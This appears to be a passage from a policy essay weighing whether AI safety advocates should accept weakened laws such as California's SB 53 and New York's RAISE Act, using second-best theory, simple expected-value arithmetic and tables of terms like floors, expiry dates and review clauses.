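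The kind of danger matters too. Fraud causes many separate losses, so a rule that prevents a tenth of them does about a tenth of the good. A stolen model that can design pathogens needs to get out only once. Suppose five developers each have such a model, each has an independent 10% chance of losing it to thieves, and a law makes four of them perfectly secure. The chance of at least one theft falls from

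1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

to 10%, which is a large gain from an incomplete law. If each developer instead had a 90% chance of losing its model, the same law would reduce the risk from nearly 100% to 90%. A pessimist will therefore see a threshold in situations where a moderate sees steady progress, even if they agree completely about what the law does.

### When part of a good package is worse than none

A weak law at the bottom of either curve is useless, but a law with a missing part can also do harm, for reasons the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in their 1956 theory of the second best. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) explains the idea with a chocolate cake. A cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate would do better to make something else or buy a cake than to follow the rest of the recipe.

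Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the mathematics. A planner chooses amounts of *n* goods to maximize welfare *F*, within the limits *G* of what the economy can produce. At the best possible outcome, every good *i* satisfies

F_i / F_n = G_i / G_n

where F_i is the welfare gained from slightly more of good *i*, G_i measures its production cost, and good *n* serves as the unit of comparison. In words, the rate at which consumers would swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose the planner can't meet this condition for good 1, perhaps because of a monopoly that nobody can break up:

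F_1 / F_n = k × G_1 / G_n, where k is not 1.

Lipsey and Lancaster solved the problem again with this added constraint. They found that the best remaining outcome usually breaks the other conditions as well, even though the planner could still meet them. One of their examples has a competitive industry, a monopoly the government can't control and a second monopoly that it regulates. In an ideal economy, the regulated company would charge its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In this example it should generally charge more, partly because a very low price would draw too many customers away from the overpriced monopoly.

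The effect of a clause in a bill can depend on the bill's other clauses in the same way. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, with the same invented numbers as before, a bill might require at least 0.6 from the developer of a general-purpose model and at least 0.9 from the firm that adapts it. Products would then reach a safety level of 1.1, compared with 1.0 under no law.

If legislators try to win votes by deleting the developer's duty, only the other firm's weak floor is left, which backfires, and safety falls to 0.9. If they delete the other firm's duty instead, safety stays at 1.1. A wider range of floors is harmful when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

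Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models, which is a sensible case for doing both. In the model, the problem is a compromise that keeps only weak duties on the industries. A federal bill that offers safety duties in exchange for a ban on state laws carries a similar risk, because amendments could remove the duties and leave the ban. The result would be the kind of law that the AI Now Institute calls as bad as none.

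The theory applies only when the parts interact. If each clause protects people regardless of the others, any one of them is better than nothing. Most of what remained in SB 53 seems to work this way. Whistleblower protection is useful even without audits, although audits would make it more useful.

Wiens adds that the warning applies when something upsets the balance between two aims, not when one aim merely hits a limit. In his example, a society values freedom, equality and security, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ideal mix is about 0.67, 0.76 and 0.76. If equality can't rise above 0.6, the society unsurprisingly does best by leaving freedom where it is and raising security to 0.96. Likewise, an advocate who can get only limited audits should probably ask for more of a substitute, such as government inspections, and needn't redesign the whole bill.

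The theory isn't an argument against all partial reform, either. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, says it shows only that policymakers shouldn't assume every step toward the ideal is an improvement. He does think a policymaker who can't tell which direction is better should change nothing, because under the usual assumptions a small step in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal step in the right direction does good. But for most AI rules the better direction is fairly clear. It is hard to see, for example, how telling a regulator about a stolen model would make anyone less safe.

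Second-best theory won't identify the dangerous compromises, but it gives a negotiator a good reason to ask what else in a bill depends on the clause about to be cut. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, is too harsh in dismissing the theory as a blackboard exercise that can't advance real policy debates.

### Working out whether to accept

Suppose a strong law would be worth 100 and legislators offer a weak one worth 10. If advocates refuse it, there is a 30% chance of getting the strong law later, and otherwise there will be no law. Refusing is worth

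0.30 × 100 = 30.

If they accept, they keep the weak law unless a strong one replaces it. Call the chance of that *q*. Accepting is worth

100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 90q.

This is more than 30 if *q* is above 20/90, or about 22%. So accepting is better unless the weak law cuts the chance of a strong one from 30% to below 22%.

Suppose the weak law is worth only 1, as someone who believes in a high threshold might think. Accepting is then worth 1 + 99q, and the limit rises to 29/99, or about 29%. Accepting is better only if the weak law reduces the chance of a strong one by less than one percentage point.

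Advocates who expect steady gains can therefore accept a weak law even if they are quite worried about entrenchment. Those who believe in a threshold would need to know the law's political effect to within a percentage point. The evidence on entrenchment and ratcheting is nowhere near that precise, so they could reasonably accept or reject the law.

The calculation assumes that refusal kills the weak law. Advocates rarely have that much power, and a rejected law may come back. If the weak law later passed in half of the cases where the strong one failed, refusing would be worth

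30 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 33.5

and the limit would rise from 22% to 26%. If legislators will pass the weak law whatever advocates say, refusing to endorse it achieves little, except perhaps to keep pressure on for more.

The 30% may also be too hopeful. The closest test is Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which led to a weaker law a year later, though the test is imperfect because Newsom wasn't holding out for something stronger. Still, advocates who plan to refuse a weakened law should be able to say who would pass the better one and why that person hasn't already.

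### Limited effort and short deadlines

Advocates also have to decide where to spend their time. With the first set of numbers, raising the chance of a strong law by one percentage point is worth 1, and doing the same for the weak law is worth 0.1. To be as useful as a month of lobbying for the strong law, a month of lobbying for the weak one must therefore raise its chances by about ten times as much. If the weak law is worth 1 instead of 10, it must raise them by a hundred times as much. This is possible when a state bill is days from a close vote and the strong proposal is a treaty that no government has drafted.

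Dickens thinks most effort should go to strong rules, but he sees little harm in publicly supporting a weak bill that has no stronger rival, and he puts SB 53 and the RAISE Act in this category. His view fits the final choice between SB 53 and nothing better than it fits the months when legislators were still deciding whether to keep the audits, because praise for the weaker version could then have helped the people trying to remove them. Dickens also admits that a group that wants a global ban may confuse people by campaigning for disclosure, though he expects most to understand.

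Short deadlines strengthen the case for accepting a weak law. Salib points out that large language models took about four years to go from "useless curiosities" to elite programmers, so a better law in several years' time may arrive too late. The value of refusing a weak law depends on the chance of passing a strong one before the dangerous models appear. Suppose a strong law is worth 100, a weak one is worth 10, and the deadline reduces that chance from 30% to 8%. Refusing is then worth 8, so accepting the weak law is better even if it rules out a strong one forever.

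The table shows how high the chance of a strong law must remain for a diluted one to be worth accepting. A law has negative worth if it does harm by itself, as when a weak federal law displaces better state laws.

| Worth of the weak law | If refusal leaves a 30% chance of a strong law | If refusal leaves an 8% chance |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Above 36% | Above 16% |
| 1 | Above 29% | Above 7% |
| 10 | Above 22% | Any chance, even zero |
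| 40 | Any chance, even zero | Any chance, even zero |

In the first row, accepting makes sense only if the harmful law makes a strong law more likely than refusing would. That is a strange bet, and advocates should want very good evidence before making it.

Dickens draws the opposite conclusion from short deadlines. If weak rules can't prevent extinction and there may be no time for a second round, he would rather work on strong rules now. The second row shows why the two conclusions are compatible, since even an 8% chance of the strong law is worth protecting for someone who values the weak law at 1.

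Bullock points out that governments need years to build expertise, and *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, applies this point to transformative AI in general. A weak law that creates a competent office may therefore be worth more than its duties suggest. New York's final RAISE Act does better than SB 53 by this measure.

### Terms that make a weak law safer to accept

Advocates who can't get a stronger law may still be able to bargain for terms that make the weaker one easier to strengthen later. The table gives an example of each of five such terms. The two federal measures in the table have not passed.

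| Term | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A floor instead of a ceiling | The FRONTIER Act, as revised in November 2026, lets states keep stricter laws | No Republican sponsor |
| An expiry date | The Great American AI Act draft limits its ban on state laws to three years | The federal body's authority expires too |
| Power to write rules | New York's RAISE Act lets a new state office write rules | The law still has no ban on dangerous releases |
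| Scheduled review | Illinois's SB 315 requires annual reports, with any recommended changes, from 2029 | Legislators can ignore them |
| Data collection | The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires reports of some incidents that harm nobody | It bars states from adding their own reporting duties |

A floor is the most valuable of these in a federal bill because it lets states make up for whatever Congress leaves out. The usual reason for accepting a ceiling on state rules is that conflicting state laws would burden companies. Salib argues that there is no need to give up state powers in advance, because Congress can override state laws if they ever become a real problem. A state can also protect its own standards, as Illinois did by accepting federal rules only if their audits are at least as strict as its own.

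If a ceiling on state rules is unavoidable, an expiry date limits the damage. Advocates should want the ceiling to expire but not the safety duties. Companies that want to keep an expiring ceiling need a new law and have to offer something for it, whereas if the safety duties are about to expire, the public needs the new law and companies can simply wait.

Giving an agency the power to write rules addresses the complaint about SB 1047's threshold, since an agency can update a number much faster than a legislature can. A good clause would let the agency raise or lower the threshold and add measures other than computing power. The clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act allows changes in only one direction.

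The case for scheduled review is that nobody knows yet which dangers will matter most. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities once worried that train passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected exploding boilers. They reject the idea that governments get only one shot at regulating AI, and want regulators to collect evidence and adjust the rules continuously. They admit this is difficult, because institutions prefer stability and rules tend to persist even when the evidence changes.

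A review can weaken a law as easily as strengthen it. In the autumn of 2025, the European Commission announced plans to revise the AI Act before all of it had come into force, and commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the plans. A review clause is safer if it keeps existing duties in force until a replacement passes, names an independent body to do the review, and requires legislators to vote on that body's recommendations.

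Data collection is worth asking for when little else is available, because reviewers will need evidence. A company will find it harder to object to reporting a loss of control than to a ban, and the reports may later show whether a ban is necessary. The definition of a reportable incident should cover near misses, since California's left out the Hugging Face hack. Much also depends on how officials use their powers after a law passes. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state, so advocates who accepted the weaker bill still have a reason to watch it.
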